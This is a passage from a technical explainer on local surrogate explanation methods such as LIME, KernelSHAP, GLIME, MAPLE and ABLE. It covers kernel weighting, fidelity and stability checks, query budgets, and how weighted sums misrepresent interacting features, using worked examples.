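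π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k parts present. For a picture in ten parts, the three kernels compare as follows:

| Parts removed | LIME, ν = 0.25 | LIME, very wide kernel | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1 | infinite |

An infinite weight means the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on that mask. Lundberg and Lee build these two conditions into the equations. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that one can instead replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

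Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in a weighted sum that have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the classifier's output for the original input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its attribution does not fall.

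With its usual settings, LIME guarantees neither local accuracy nor consistency. Its surrogate can fail to match the classifier's output even on the picture being explained. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the surrogate is the best weighted fit on the masks that the kernel emphasises, and the user can choose the kernel.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that several kernels produce attributions already known in game theory. One is the Banzhaf value, which LIME gives in the limit of a wide kernel. It averages a part's contribution equally over all sets of the other parts, while the Shapley value averages it over all orders in which the parts can be added. The two agree when the classifier is a weighted sum but can differ when parts interact. If the output is 1 only when three particular parts are all present, each of them gets 1/4 from the wide kernel and 1/3 from the Shapley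 value. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that choosing LIME's kernel or the Shapley kernel strongly affects how much credit each feature gets for non-linear effects.

Shapley values are attractive when someone has to divide a score among its reasons, because they add up correctly. But this only guarantees that the surrogate matches the classifier on two masks, the full one and the empty one. It can still be badly wrong on the masks in between. KernelSHAP is also no more local than LIME. Its kernel is symmetrical, so it gives as much weight to a picture with one part left as to a picture with one part missing, although the first looks far less like anything the classifier saw in training.

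The three properties also do not define what it means for a part to be absent. If absent parts are replaced differently, the same theorem gives a different set of unique values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain a prediction by a sum, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on assumptions of this kind and that studies should report them.

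Exact Shapley values require the output for every mask. With 20 features there are about a million masks, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond that. KernelSHAP therefore fits the regression to a sample of masks, so its results are estimates. The regression uses the sample efficiently because each output helps to estimate all the attributions. *An unexpected unity* compared the regression with averaging directly over random feature orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. The regression's estimates of the Shapley values were much more accurate for both.

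### Drawing masks nearer to the original

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows how LIME can fail when nearly every mask removes about half the parts of an image. The classifier assigned a probability of 99.46% to the correct class for a photograph of a hyena. With 50 parts, the outputs for the altered images varied enough for LIME to find the important region. With 200 parts, almost all the outputs were low, so the regression had almost no variation to explain and LIME gave nearly the same tiny weight to every part.

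Their remedy is to draw a number q between 0 and 1 for each mask and keep every part with probability q. All counts of kept parts then become equally likely, much as in the sampling that the 2016 paper describes. To compensate for the changed proportions, they multiply the weight of a mask that keeps i of d parts by

(d + 1) × C(d, i) / 2^d

They ran both versions ten times on each of 150 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into 50, 100, 150 and 200 parts and drawing 1,000 masks per run. With the new sampling, the outputs covered much more of the range between zero and the original probability, and nearly uniform maps became much rarer. The surrogates also fitted better on average.

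Drawing more images that resemble the original almost inevitably widens the range. The contrast in the maps is harder to interpret, because the correction factor largely removes those images from the fit. With 50 parts, the factor is about 5.7 for a mask that keeps half of them and about 0.0000001 for a mask that removes only five. Both versions would converge on the same weights with enough queries, so stronger contrast is not in itself evidence of greater accuracy. Rashid and colleagues mention giving all the counts equal weight instead, but they did not test this. It would change what the surrogate measures and make the fit more local than LIME's.

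Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, move the weighting into the sampling itself. Their basic version keeps each part with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and counts all the resulting images equally. With unlimited queries and the penalty scaled to match, this gives the same surrogate as fair coin flips with the weight exp(−s/σ²), where s is again the number of missing parts. The queries go to images that matter for the fit instead of to images that the kernel would then nearly ignore. At σ = 0.5 the probability is 0.98, so a picture in 50 parts loses about one part at a time. At σ = 1 it is 0.73, and the picture loses about 13.

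On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME with σ = 0.25 selected quite different sets of top 20 parts from run to run, with a Jaccard coefficient of about 0.4 even after 2,000 queries. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME became stable after 200 to 400 queries. They attribute LIME's instability to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate, as it did in the three-part example with only eight queries. Under their formula, an image that has lost 10 of 20 parts gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. However, the default image software uses cosine distance and gives the same image a weight of 0.50. Their explanation therefore does not apply to that default, and their stability figures may not apply either.

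The basic version also has a problem at σ = 0.25, because the formula for p then keeps each part with a probability of about 0.9999999. A sample of 400 images would probably contain only copies of the unaltered picture. A surrogate fitted to those copies would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing, so the analyst needs a larger σ.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of removing parts. The altered inputs stay close to the original, and nothing has to be replaced. But this measures something different, because a classifier may respond differently to faint noise on a part than to the part's removal. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate GLIME and LIME on a scale from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, people rated how well the explanations matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how well the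 explanations helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33. Matching intuition is a weak test of accuracy, but helping people understand mistakes is closer to what users need.

### Neighbourhoods from data and from the decision boundary

For tables, an analyst who has the training data doesn't need artificial inputs. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which chooses real examples as neighbours. It first trains a random forest to predict the black box's outputs. Each tree sorts the examples into groups, called leaves, whose outputs are similar. Two examples that often land in the same leaf count as close, even if some of their values differ widely.

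Suppose the forest has two trees. The input lands in a leaf with four training examples in the first tree and in a leaf with two in the second. An example that shares both leaves gets the weight ½ × (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.375, and one that shares only the first gets ½ × 1/4 = 0.125. MAPLE then fits a weighted linear regression to these examples. It uses only the features that best separated the outputs at the first split of the trees, and it chooses how many to use by testing accuracy on held-out data.

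The neighbourhood therefore stretches along features that don't affect the output and ends where the output changes abruptly. Plumb and colleagues report more faithful explanations than LIME's on several datasets from the UCI collection, a standard source of test data for machine learning. However, MAPLE can miss sharp thresholds. If a loan model rejects everyone with an income below €30,000, the neighbours of an applicant at €32,000 may all lie above the threshold, in which case income gets a coefficient of zero. Users can notice this by checking the range of the neighbours' incomes. A range that starts abruptly at €30,000 and extends far above €32,000 suggests a threshold nearby.

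*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its surrogate to points near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Khadka, Lei and colleagues argue that a surrogate fitted around an input far from the boundary may reproduce the classifier's answers without learning where they change. ABLE first creates 150 neighbours by adding small random noise to the input. For each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and then a second attack from the flipped point to get back to the original class. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability, to separate the two classes in the 150 pairs. The regression's coefficients are the explanation.

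Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on three kinds of neural network for each of six tabular datasets. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. The best version of ABLE averaged 0.906, while LIME and GLIME both averaged 0.502. Some version of ABLE came first for 16 of the 18 networks. ABLE's explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly, though the gap was narrower. The average overlap between the top five features before and after the change was 0.932 for the most stable version of ABLE, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME.

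Three of the four versions of ABLE use gradients, so they do not work on a true black box. The fourth, which needs only queries, averaged 0.831 in fidelity and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. The fidelity scores are not strictly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on neighbours drawn by its own procedure. They drew ABLE's neighbours from within a small radius of the input, which they had chosen because it gave the highest fidelity. A classifier is usually easier to imitate over a small region than over a large one, so part of ABLE's lead may come from an easier test.

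## Checking fidelity and stability

LIME produces a map for any input, however badly the surrogate fits. Before relying on a map, an analyst should check how closely the surrogate matches the classifier and whether a second run gives the same result. Both checks need only extra queries to the classifier.

### Fit on fresh masks

The usual fidelity score is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

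Here yᵢ is the classifier's output for the i-th altered image, gᵢ is the surrogate's estimate, πᵢ is the image's weight and ȳ is the weighted average output. The fraction compares the surrogate's error with the error of always guessing the average. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out that a negative score means the explanation does worse than a constant.

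Suppose an analyst tests a surrogate on four masks that remove the same number of parts and so have equal weights:

| Mask | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0032 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.3207, so R² is 0.99. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, is 0.028. Reporting both helps because a surrogate can have a low RMSE and still explain nothing. If all the outputs lie between 0.01 and 0.03, a surrogate that gives every part a weight of zero can have an RMSE below 0.01, although its R² is zero.

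Fidelity should be tested on new masks. LIME's software calculates R² on the masks it used for the fit, and a regression with many parts will always fit some of the noise in its own data. With 200 parts and 1,000 equally weighted masks, an unpenalised regression would reach an R² of about 0.2 even if the outputs were unrelated to the parts. On new masks, its R² would be negative. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures RMSE on 50,000 generated samples within a set distance of the input.

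A very narrow kernel can also make the error misleadingly small, because almost all the weight falls on the original input and a constant can match one point exactly. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's surrogate may degenerate in this way as the kernel width approaches zero.

There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable R². A low score means a weighted sum misses much of the classifier's behaviour, and scores tend to fall as more parts of the input must occur together to change the output.

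### Masked images, realistic inputs and the decision boundary

A high R² on fresh masks shows that the surrogate matches the classifier on images with patches painted over, but it does not measure how well they match on other images. If two classifiers agree on every masked version of a photograph, LIME produces the same explanation and the same R² for both, even if they disagree on every other photograph. Because a classifier can behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones, a good-looking explanation does not rule out that its maker built it to mislead.

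Testing the surrogate on realistic inputs requires a separate sample. For tabular data, the analyst can use real rows close to the one being explained. For an image, they can fill the removed parts by inpainting and check whether the surrogate still predicts the classifier's outputs. If flat grey patches lower the classifier's confidence but plausible background does not, the surrogate's weights may partly reflect the patches themselves.

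The size of the neighbourhood matters too. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures fidelity within a chosen radius of the input. On a toy dataset shaped like two half-moons, LIME did poorly where the classifier's boundary near the input differed from the boundary that best fits the whole dataset, because the surrogate had picked up the overall trend instead of the local one.

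A surrogate can match the classifier's probabilities closely and still predict a different class near the decision boundary. In the table above, the classifier gives masks 2 and 3 probabilities just above 0.5, while the surrogate gives them probabilities just below. If the threshold is 0.5, the surrogate gets the class wrong for half the masks despite its R² of 0.99. An analyst who wants to know what would change a decision should therefore sample inputs near the boundary and count how often the two models agree on the class.

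*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) compares a version of LIME with a surrogate fitted to the decision boundary of an image network. The LIME surrogate explained only 21.7% of the variance in the network's probabilities. The boundary surrogate had high fidelity, but this was measured by how often it predicted the right class on its own sample, so the two scores are not comparable. A fairer comparison is how far one has to move from the input, in the direction each explanation gives, before the class changes. The boundary surrogate did much better on this test.

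### How many queries are enough

The convergence proof by Garreau and Mardaoui comes with a bound on the number of queries. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, LIME's coefficients are within ε of their settled values with probability at least 1 − η once the number of queries reaches the order of

ε⁻² × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η)

where d is the number of parts and ν is the kernel width.

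With 50 parts, the default width of 0.25, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, d⁷ is about 8 × 10¹¹ and e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound comes to about 4 × 10⁴² queries, before a constant factor that the formula omits. But a picture in 50 parts has only about 10¹⁵ masks, and querying each once would give the settled values exactly, so the bound is no use for choosing a sample size. A kernel width of 25 makes the exponential factor almost 1, but the bound is still about 7 × 10¹⁴ queries. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many parts or the kernel is narrow.

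Ordinary regression theory gives a more useful estimate. With equally weighted masks, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly 2s/√n, where s is the typical size of the surrogate's error and n is the number of queries. If s is 0.2 and n is 1,000, the standard error is about 0.013, and two parts whose weights differ by less than about 0.035 could easily swap ranks in another run. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

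### Repeating the explanation

The most direct test of stability is to run LIME several times with different random seeds and compare the highest-ranked parts. If two lists of five share four parts, their Jaccard coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67; with three shared parts, it is 0.43. The analyst can then halve and double the kernel width, and finally change the segmentation. Different segmentations produce different parts, so the analyst should compare the highlighted pixels instead.

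A related test changes the input slightly instead of the seed. Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by no more than a set distance. A method with no randomness passes the seed test because it gives the same answer on every run, but it may still fail this one by giving very different answers for two nearly identical inputs.

The effect of changing a setting is only informative when compared with how much explanations vary between reruns. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, showed this with a random forest that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced exact ages with three, five or ten coarse values, chosen in two ways, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people before and after. LIME's weight for age changed under all six versions,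 but the typical change was larger than the change between two runs on the original data in only two of them. R² would not have revealed this instability, since its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout.

Kernel width can have a large effect on LIME's coefficients. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) halved the width for a random forest trained on German credit data, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably close to zero, and rerunning LIME at a single width would show how many signs flip by chance.

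The choice of parts also affects stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports large differences between segmentations, measured by the average rank correlation between runs:

| Parts | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes with a 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |

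These runs used black replacements, a different kernel and no ridge penalty, so the figures do not describe LIME's defaults. They do show that fidelity can be higher where stability is lower, since quickshift fitted better than SLIC but was much less stable. Refining the grid around the text boxes from 10 by 10 to 30 by 10 also raised R² from 0.244 to 0.285 but lowered agreement from 0.763 to 0.615. Overfitting would produce this pattern if the study calculated R² on the masks used for the fit.

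Using fewer parts easily increases stability, but it can hide what the analyst is looking for. If a single part covered the whole page, the explanation would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show which areas of the page affected the classification.

### Is SHAP more stable?

Recent comparisons mostly favour SHAP. In Patel's experiment, the rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and LIME's weight for age was about five times noisier. But KernelSHAP used 60,000 classifier outputs (1,500 masks, each averaged over 40 rows of data), while LIME used 5,000. Twelve times as many queries would reduce LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, so the difference in queries could account for much of the gap. Each method usually gave the same top three features from one run to the next.

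Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, gave both methods the same number of samples and the same background data. They ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and recorded how widely each feature's score varied. To compare two features, they calculated how far the distributions of their scores overlap:

distance = 1 − (area the two distributions share) / (total area they cover)

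If both distributions are bell-shaped with the same spread, the distance is 0.55 when their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.98 when they are four apart. Conti and colleagues then counted how many features, starting from the top of the ranking, stay separated by at least a chosen distance, which shows how far down a reader can trust the order.

For random forests, SHAP's trustworthy ranking was at least as long as LIME's for every input in the churn and diabetes datasets, for 96% of inputs in the mobile dataset and for 74% in the heart disease dataset. A trustworthy ranking can be short because two features matter equally, rather than because of the method, and in that case more samples will not settle which feature comes first.

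### Stable weights on the wrong variables

Exact Shapley values have no sampling noise, but they can still mislead. Amoukou and Brunel demonstrate this with a model that switches between two formulas:

f = X₁ + X₂ when X₆ ≤ 0

f = X₃ + X₄ when X₆ > 0

There are six independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model ignores X₅. For an input with a negative X₆, the values of X₃ and X₄ make no difference to the output. Their Shapley values are usually not zero, though, as a small example shows:

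| Variable | Value | Role for this input | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.2 | in the formula | 0.150 |
| X₂ | 0.1 | in the formula | 0.075 |
| X₃ | 0.9 | none | 0.225 |
| X₄ | 0.8 | none | 0.200 |
| X₆ | −0.5 | selects the formula | −0.350 |

The calculation switches the variables on in every order and averages over those still off. While X₆ is off, the second formula applies half the time, so switching on X₃ adds half its value, or 0.45. Once X₆ is on, X₃ adds nothing. Since X₃ comes before X₆ in half the orders, its Shapley value is 0.225. By the same reasoning, X₁ gets three quarters of its value, or 0.15. The two variables that play no role therefore rank above the two in the formula.

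Shapley values divide the difference between this prediction and the average one, and X₃ affects that difference. Reading them as a list of the variables the model used for this input is a mistake. Amoukou and Brunel proved that local Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant variables in piecewise linear models generally.

For LIME, they have experiments but no theorem. The cause is similar. LIME draws altered rows from the whole range of the data, so about half of them fall under the other formula. If all rows count equally, the best weighted sum is ½(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄), whichever formula applies to the input. Its R² is 0.5, not far below the median Patel measured for LIME on the census data. A surrogate with a moderate R² can therefore give irrelevant variables as much weight as relevant ones.

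Amoukou and Brunel left out X₆ and checked how many of each method's top two variables were in the active formula. LIME scored 53% and Shapley values 41%, while picking two of X₁ to X₄ at random would score 50%. The calculation above multiplies the relevant variables by three quarters and the irrelevant ones by one quarter, so exact Shapley values should get more than half the choices right. The 41% is hard to reconcile with this, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the score.

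Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same variables matter. Within each group, it measures how much leaving out a variable increases the prediction error. It scored 97% on this model and 67% on a more complicated one with interactions. It needs additional trained models and a whole dataset of inputs and outputs, and its results depend on finding the right groups.

A few extra queries can expose this kind of mistake in a single explanation. Changing X₃ from 0.9 to −0.9 leaves the output at 0.3, so X₃ should not have the largest positive weight as a local influence. With an image, the analyst can remove each of the top five parts from the original, one at a time. This check can miss parts that substitute for one another, because removing either one alone does not change the output.

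### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that explain predictions with additive weights. The right-hand column below applies it to LIME and the photograph of bread:

| Item | Example for LIME |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Inception V3, probability of "Bagel" |
| Features and display | Quickshift superpixels and settings, top five positive parts |
| Reference | Mean colour of each part |
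| Distribution of altered inputs | Each part kept or replaced with equal probability |
| Sampling design | Independent masks, cosine distance, kernel width 0.25 |
| Mathematical guarantees | Weights need not add up to the output |
| Budget and randomness | 1,000 queries, seeds, spread over ten runs |
| Sanity check | Whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised |
| Fidelity and stability | R² on fresh masks, overlap of the top five parts |
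| Known failure modes | Parts that resemble their replacement, unrealistic altered images |

The sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside analyst usually can't run it. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results for this check has no entries for LIME or KernelSHAP.

They also warn against relying on one fidelity measure, because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another. The checklist makes an explanation easier to reproduce and criticise, but it sets no minimum scores, so researchers could complete every item and still present a map from a surrogate with an R² of 0.2.

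## How a weighted sum scores combinations of parts

A surrogate can fit badly because the parts are poorly chosen or the sample is too small. Even with ideal parts and every mask queried, it can still fit badly because a weighted sum has only one number for each part. If a part matters only when another part is present, or only when that other part is absent, its number is an average of its different effects in those situations.

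### Three rules for two parts

Suppose a factory camera photographs a metal bracket with two screws. Each screw is one part of the picture, and bare metal replaces any screw that is removed. An AND classifier outputs 1 if both screws are present, an OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one is present, and a matching classifier outputs 1 if both are present or both are missing.

| Mask | AND | OR | Matching |
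|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both screws) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (left only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 (right only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 (no screws) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three classifiers accept the original picture, but only the AND classifier rejects every bracket with a missing screw, so the factory needs to know which rule its camera uses.

If all four masks count equally, a screw's weight is the average output with the screw minus the average output without it. For AND these averages are 1/2 and 0, and for OR they are 1 and 1/2, so each screw gets a weight of 1/2 under both rules. For matching, the average is 1/2 with or without the screw, so the weight is zero. The surrogates for AND and OR differ only in their constants, −1/4 and +1/4, which LIME's maps do not show.

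For AND, this surrogate estimates 0.75 for the full picture, 0.25 for each picture with one screw and −0.25 for the bare bracket. Every estimate is off by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations from the average output add up to 0.75, which gives an R² of 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3.

LIME's default kernel gives different results. For a two-part picture, it gives the original a weight of 1, each picture with one screw a weight of 0.503, and the bare bracket a weight of 0.0003. The bare bracket hardly counts, so the surrogate fits the other three masks almost perfectly. AND and matching have identical outputs on those three masks, so they get the same surrogate. OR outputs 1 on all three, so the weights in its surrogate are close to zero.

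| | AND | OR | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each screw, all masks equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| R² | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weight of each screw, LIME's default kernel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R² | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value of each screw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Different rules can therefore produce the same map, and the kernel determines which ones do. A reader cannot tell AND from OR with equal weights, or AND from matching with the default kernel, even though AND and matching disagree about a bracket with no screws.

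### How the sampling decides which rules look alike

The default-kernel rows in the table apply only to a picture with exactly two parts. Real pictures have more, and the extra parts change the result even if the classifier ignores them. If the two screws are among 10 parts, LIME's default settings give each screw a weight of about 0.58 for AND, 0.42 for OR and 0.15 for matching. Among 60 parts, the weights are about 0.51, 0.49 and 0.03, which is close to the equal-weight result.

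Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived a general formula that explains this pattern. Suppose each mask keeps every part independently with probability q, and all the masks in the sample count equally. The weight of a part is then the average change in the output when that part is switched on. For the three rules it works out as follows:

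- **AND:** switching on one screw changes the output only if the other is present, so the weight is q.
- **OR:** it changes the output only if the other is absent, so the weight is 1 − q.
- **Matching:** it raises the output by 1 if the other is present and lowers it by 1 if the other is absent, so the weight is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.

LIME's default kernel behaves roughly as if q, the probability of keeping each part, were 0.58 for 10 parts and 0.51 for 60. GLIME draws its masks closer to the original input and, at σ = 0.5, keeps each part with probability 0.98. At that setting, each screw gets a weight of 0.98 under AND, 0.96 under matching, and only 0.02 under OR. Sampling closer to the original makes the explanation more local, but it gives almost no weight to parts that can stand in for each other.

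At q = 0.73, GLIME's value at σ = 1, the three weights are clearly different (0.73, 0.27 and 0.46). This does not help the reader much, because each map still shows two equally coloured screws. A classifier that adds 0.46 for each screw would get the same weights as the matching rule.

Shapley values have the same problem. Marichal and Mathonet show that a Shapley value is the average of these weights as q runs from 0 to 1. This average is 1/2 for both AND and OR, and 0 for matching. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

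Shapley values can misrepresent how strongly the output responds to each feature. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example f = X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with independent features that average zero and an input where all three equal 1. The term 2X₂X₃ contributes 2, which X₂ and X₃ share equally, so every feature has a Shapley value of 1. But a small change in X₂ or X₃ moves the output twice as much as the same change in X₁.

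*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that if the whole model is a product of such features, each one receives the same share whatever its value. For an input with the values 4 and 0.5, the product is 2 and each feature gets 1. The equal split is a reasonable way to share out the prediction, since neither feature produces anything alone, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one of them changed.

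### Rules that need more than two parts

Now suppose that the classifier outputs 1 only if p particular parts are all present. Switching on one of them changes the output only if the other p − 1 are already there. With fair coin flips this happens with probability 1/2^(p−1), which is therefore the weight of each part. The surrogate's R² is

R² = p / (2^p − 1)

The formula comes from comparing the variance of the classifier's output with the variance explained by the weighted sum. The classifier outputs 1 for a fraction 1/2^p of the masks, so the variance of its output is (2^p − 1)/4^p. Each of the p weights explains variance equal to a quarter of its square, for a total of p/4^p.

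| Parts required | Weight of each part | R² | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The figures are the same for a classifier that outputs 1 if any of the p parts is present, so they don't distinguish AND from OR for any number of parts. The Shapley values always add up to 1, because they divide the effect of a combination equally among its members, as *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) proves. The weights from the equal-weight fit add up to 1 for one or two parts, but only 0.75 for three, 0.5 for four and 0.31 for five.

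This shrinking total can rank parts in the wrong order. Imagine a classifier that adds 0.8 to its output if it detects a complete bird and 0.2 if it detects a branch. The bird covers four superpixels and the branch covers one. LIME's explanations are linear in the classifier's output, so with a wide kernel each piece of the bird gets 0.8/8 = 0.1, while the branch gets 0.2. The branch ranks first although the bird matters four times as much. Shapley values give all five superpixels 0.2. If the analyst merges the four pieces of the bird into one part, both methods give the bird 0.8 and the branch 0.2.

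Large combinations also leave LIME with very little to learn from. If a classifier needs ten parts at once, only about one random mask in 1,000 keeps all ten. A default sample of 1,000 masks would then produce one or two positive outputs and zeros for the rest. Something similar probably happened when the hyena photograph was divided into 200 parts.

### A shape detector on handwritten digits

Garreau and Mardaoui proved a version of this result for LIME itself. Their classifier looks for a fixed shape in a grey-scale image. It outputs 1 if every pixel of the shape is brighter than a threshold τ and 0 otherwise:

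f(x) = product of 1[x_u > τ] over all pixels u in the shape

Each factor is 1 if its pixel is bright enough and 0 otherwise, so a single dark pixel makes the product zero. If removed superpixels are replaced with black, removing any superpixel that contains part of the shape therefore turns the detector off. The shape affects the weights only through which superpixels it touches.

If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of exactly 1 and all the others get zero, whatever the kernel width. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) and the others get about zero. With a wide kernel, a shape that crosses two superpixels therefore gives each a weight of about 1/2, even if only one of its pixels lies in the second.

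The colour that replaces a removed superpixel can change p. If LIME fills the superpixel with its mean colour and that colour is brighter than τ, the detector still finds the bright pixels it needs there. The superpixel then gets almost no weight and no longer counts towards p. If a shape crosses three superpixels and one of them is evenly bright, the other two would each get a weight of about 1/2 instead of 1/4.

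To check the theorem, Garreau and Mardaoui placed such a detector on a handwritten digit and set the threshold at 0.5. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 altered images per run, black replacements and the default ridge penalty. The weights matched the theorem's predictions, including the halving with each additional superpixel, so the default penalty and a realistic number of queries did not disturb the result. The experiment does not show how often trained networks behave like a detector that needs every pixel of a shape.

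### Whether the weights name the right parts

LIME's map can still highlight the right parts. In the bracket example, both screws matter under every rule, and both have a positive weight in most cells of the table. Their weights are always positive for AND, and they are positive for OR as long as the sample includes enough pictures in which both screws are missing. For matching with equal weights, however, both screws get zero even though they determine the output. With 60 parts and LIME's default settings, each screw's weight is 0.03, about as large as its standard error at 1,000 queries, so the screws may not appear among the top five parts.

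Pure matching rules seem to be uncommon in practice, however. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ranked the effects of single parts and combinations in two models, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that matches images to captions. For the strongest combinations, an average of more than 80% of the smaller combinations formed by dropping one part were also among the strongest effects. An AND rule fits this pattern because each screw also has an effect by itself when averaged over the masks, whereas under a matching rule neither screw does. If most strong combinations resemble AND in this respect, a weighted sum will usually give some weight to their individual parts.

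The parts with the highest weights do not necessarily form the most influential set. Butler and colleagues found that removing the parts selected by a method that accounts for combinations changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts selected by a weighted sum.

Even a correct list of parts can mislead a reader. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, and methods that score words separately give positive weights to both "never" and "fails". These are the right words to highlight, but a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. The double negative is close to a matching rule, since the sentence should be positive with both words or neither.

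In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) measured a similar loss in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They combined four photographs into one image and wrote a text that named one to four of the objects shown. An explanation scored well if it connected each word with the right photograph, and random guessing scored 0.25. Shapley values for single parts scored 0.70 with one object named but only 0.37 with four. Explanations with a separate term for each pair of parts scored 0.83 with one object and 0.86 with four.

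The test favours explanations with pair terms, because a list of single weights cannot show that a word and a photograph belong together. Baniecki and colleagues therefore call the test a sanity check. When the text names all four objects, every photograph is relevant, so highlighting all of them tells the reader almost nothing.

### Whether the fit score warns the user

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. They also proposed using this estimate to choose between a weighted sum and other kinds of surrogate, but left that for later work.

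With equal weights, an R² of 0.67 for AND or OR indicates that the weights leave something out, and an R² of zero for matching indicates that they explain nothing. But R² does not show what is missing, because AND and OR have the same R² as well as the same weights. An R² of 0.43 could mean that three parts must all be present, that any one of three is enough, or something else.

With the default kernel and two parts, R² is misleading. It is 1.00 for both AND and matching, so the user can't tell from it that the same weights describe two different rules. For the bare bracket, the surrogate estimates −1 in both cases, while the AND classifier outputs 0 and the matching classifier outputs 1. For OR, R² is 0.00, even though the weighted RMSE is only about 0.01 and the surrogate correctly predicts that removing one screw changes nothing.

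A surrogate can also have a low average error over a whole neighbourhood but a larger error close to the input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then fitted logistic surrogates around 50 inputs near the decision boundary. The average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the surrogates' was 0.054 over the full neighbourhoods and 0.109 close to the inputs. The surrogates' error was 74% lower than that of a constant guess overall, but 26% lower close to the inputs.

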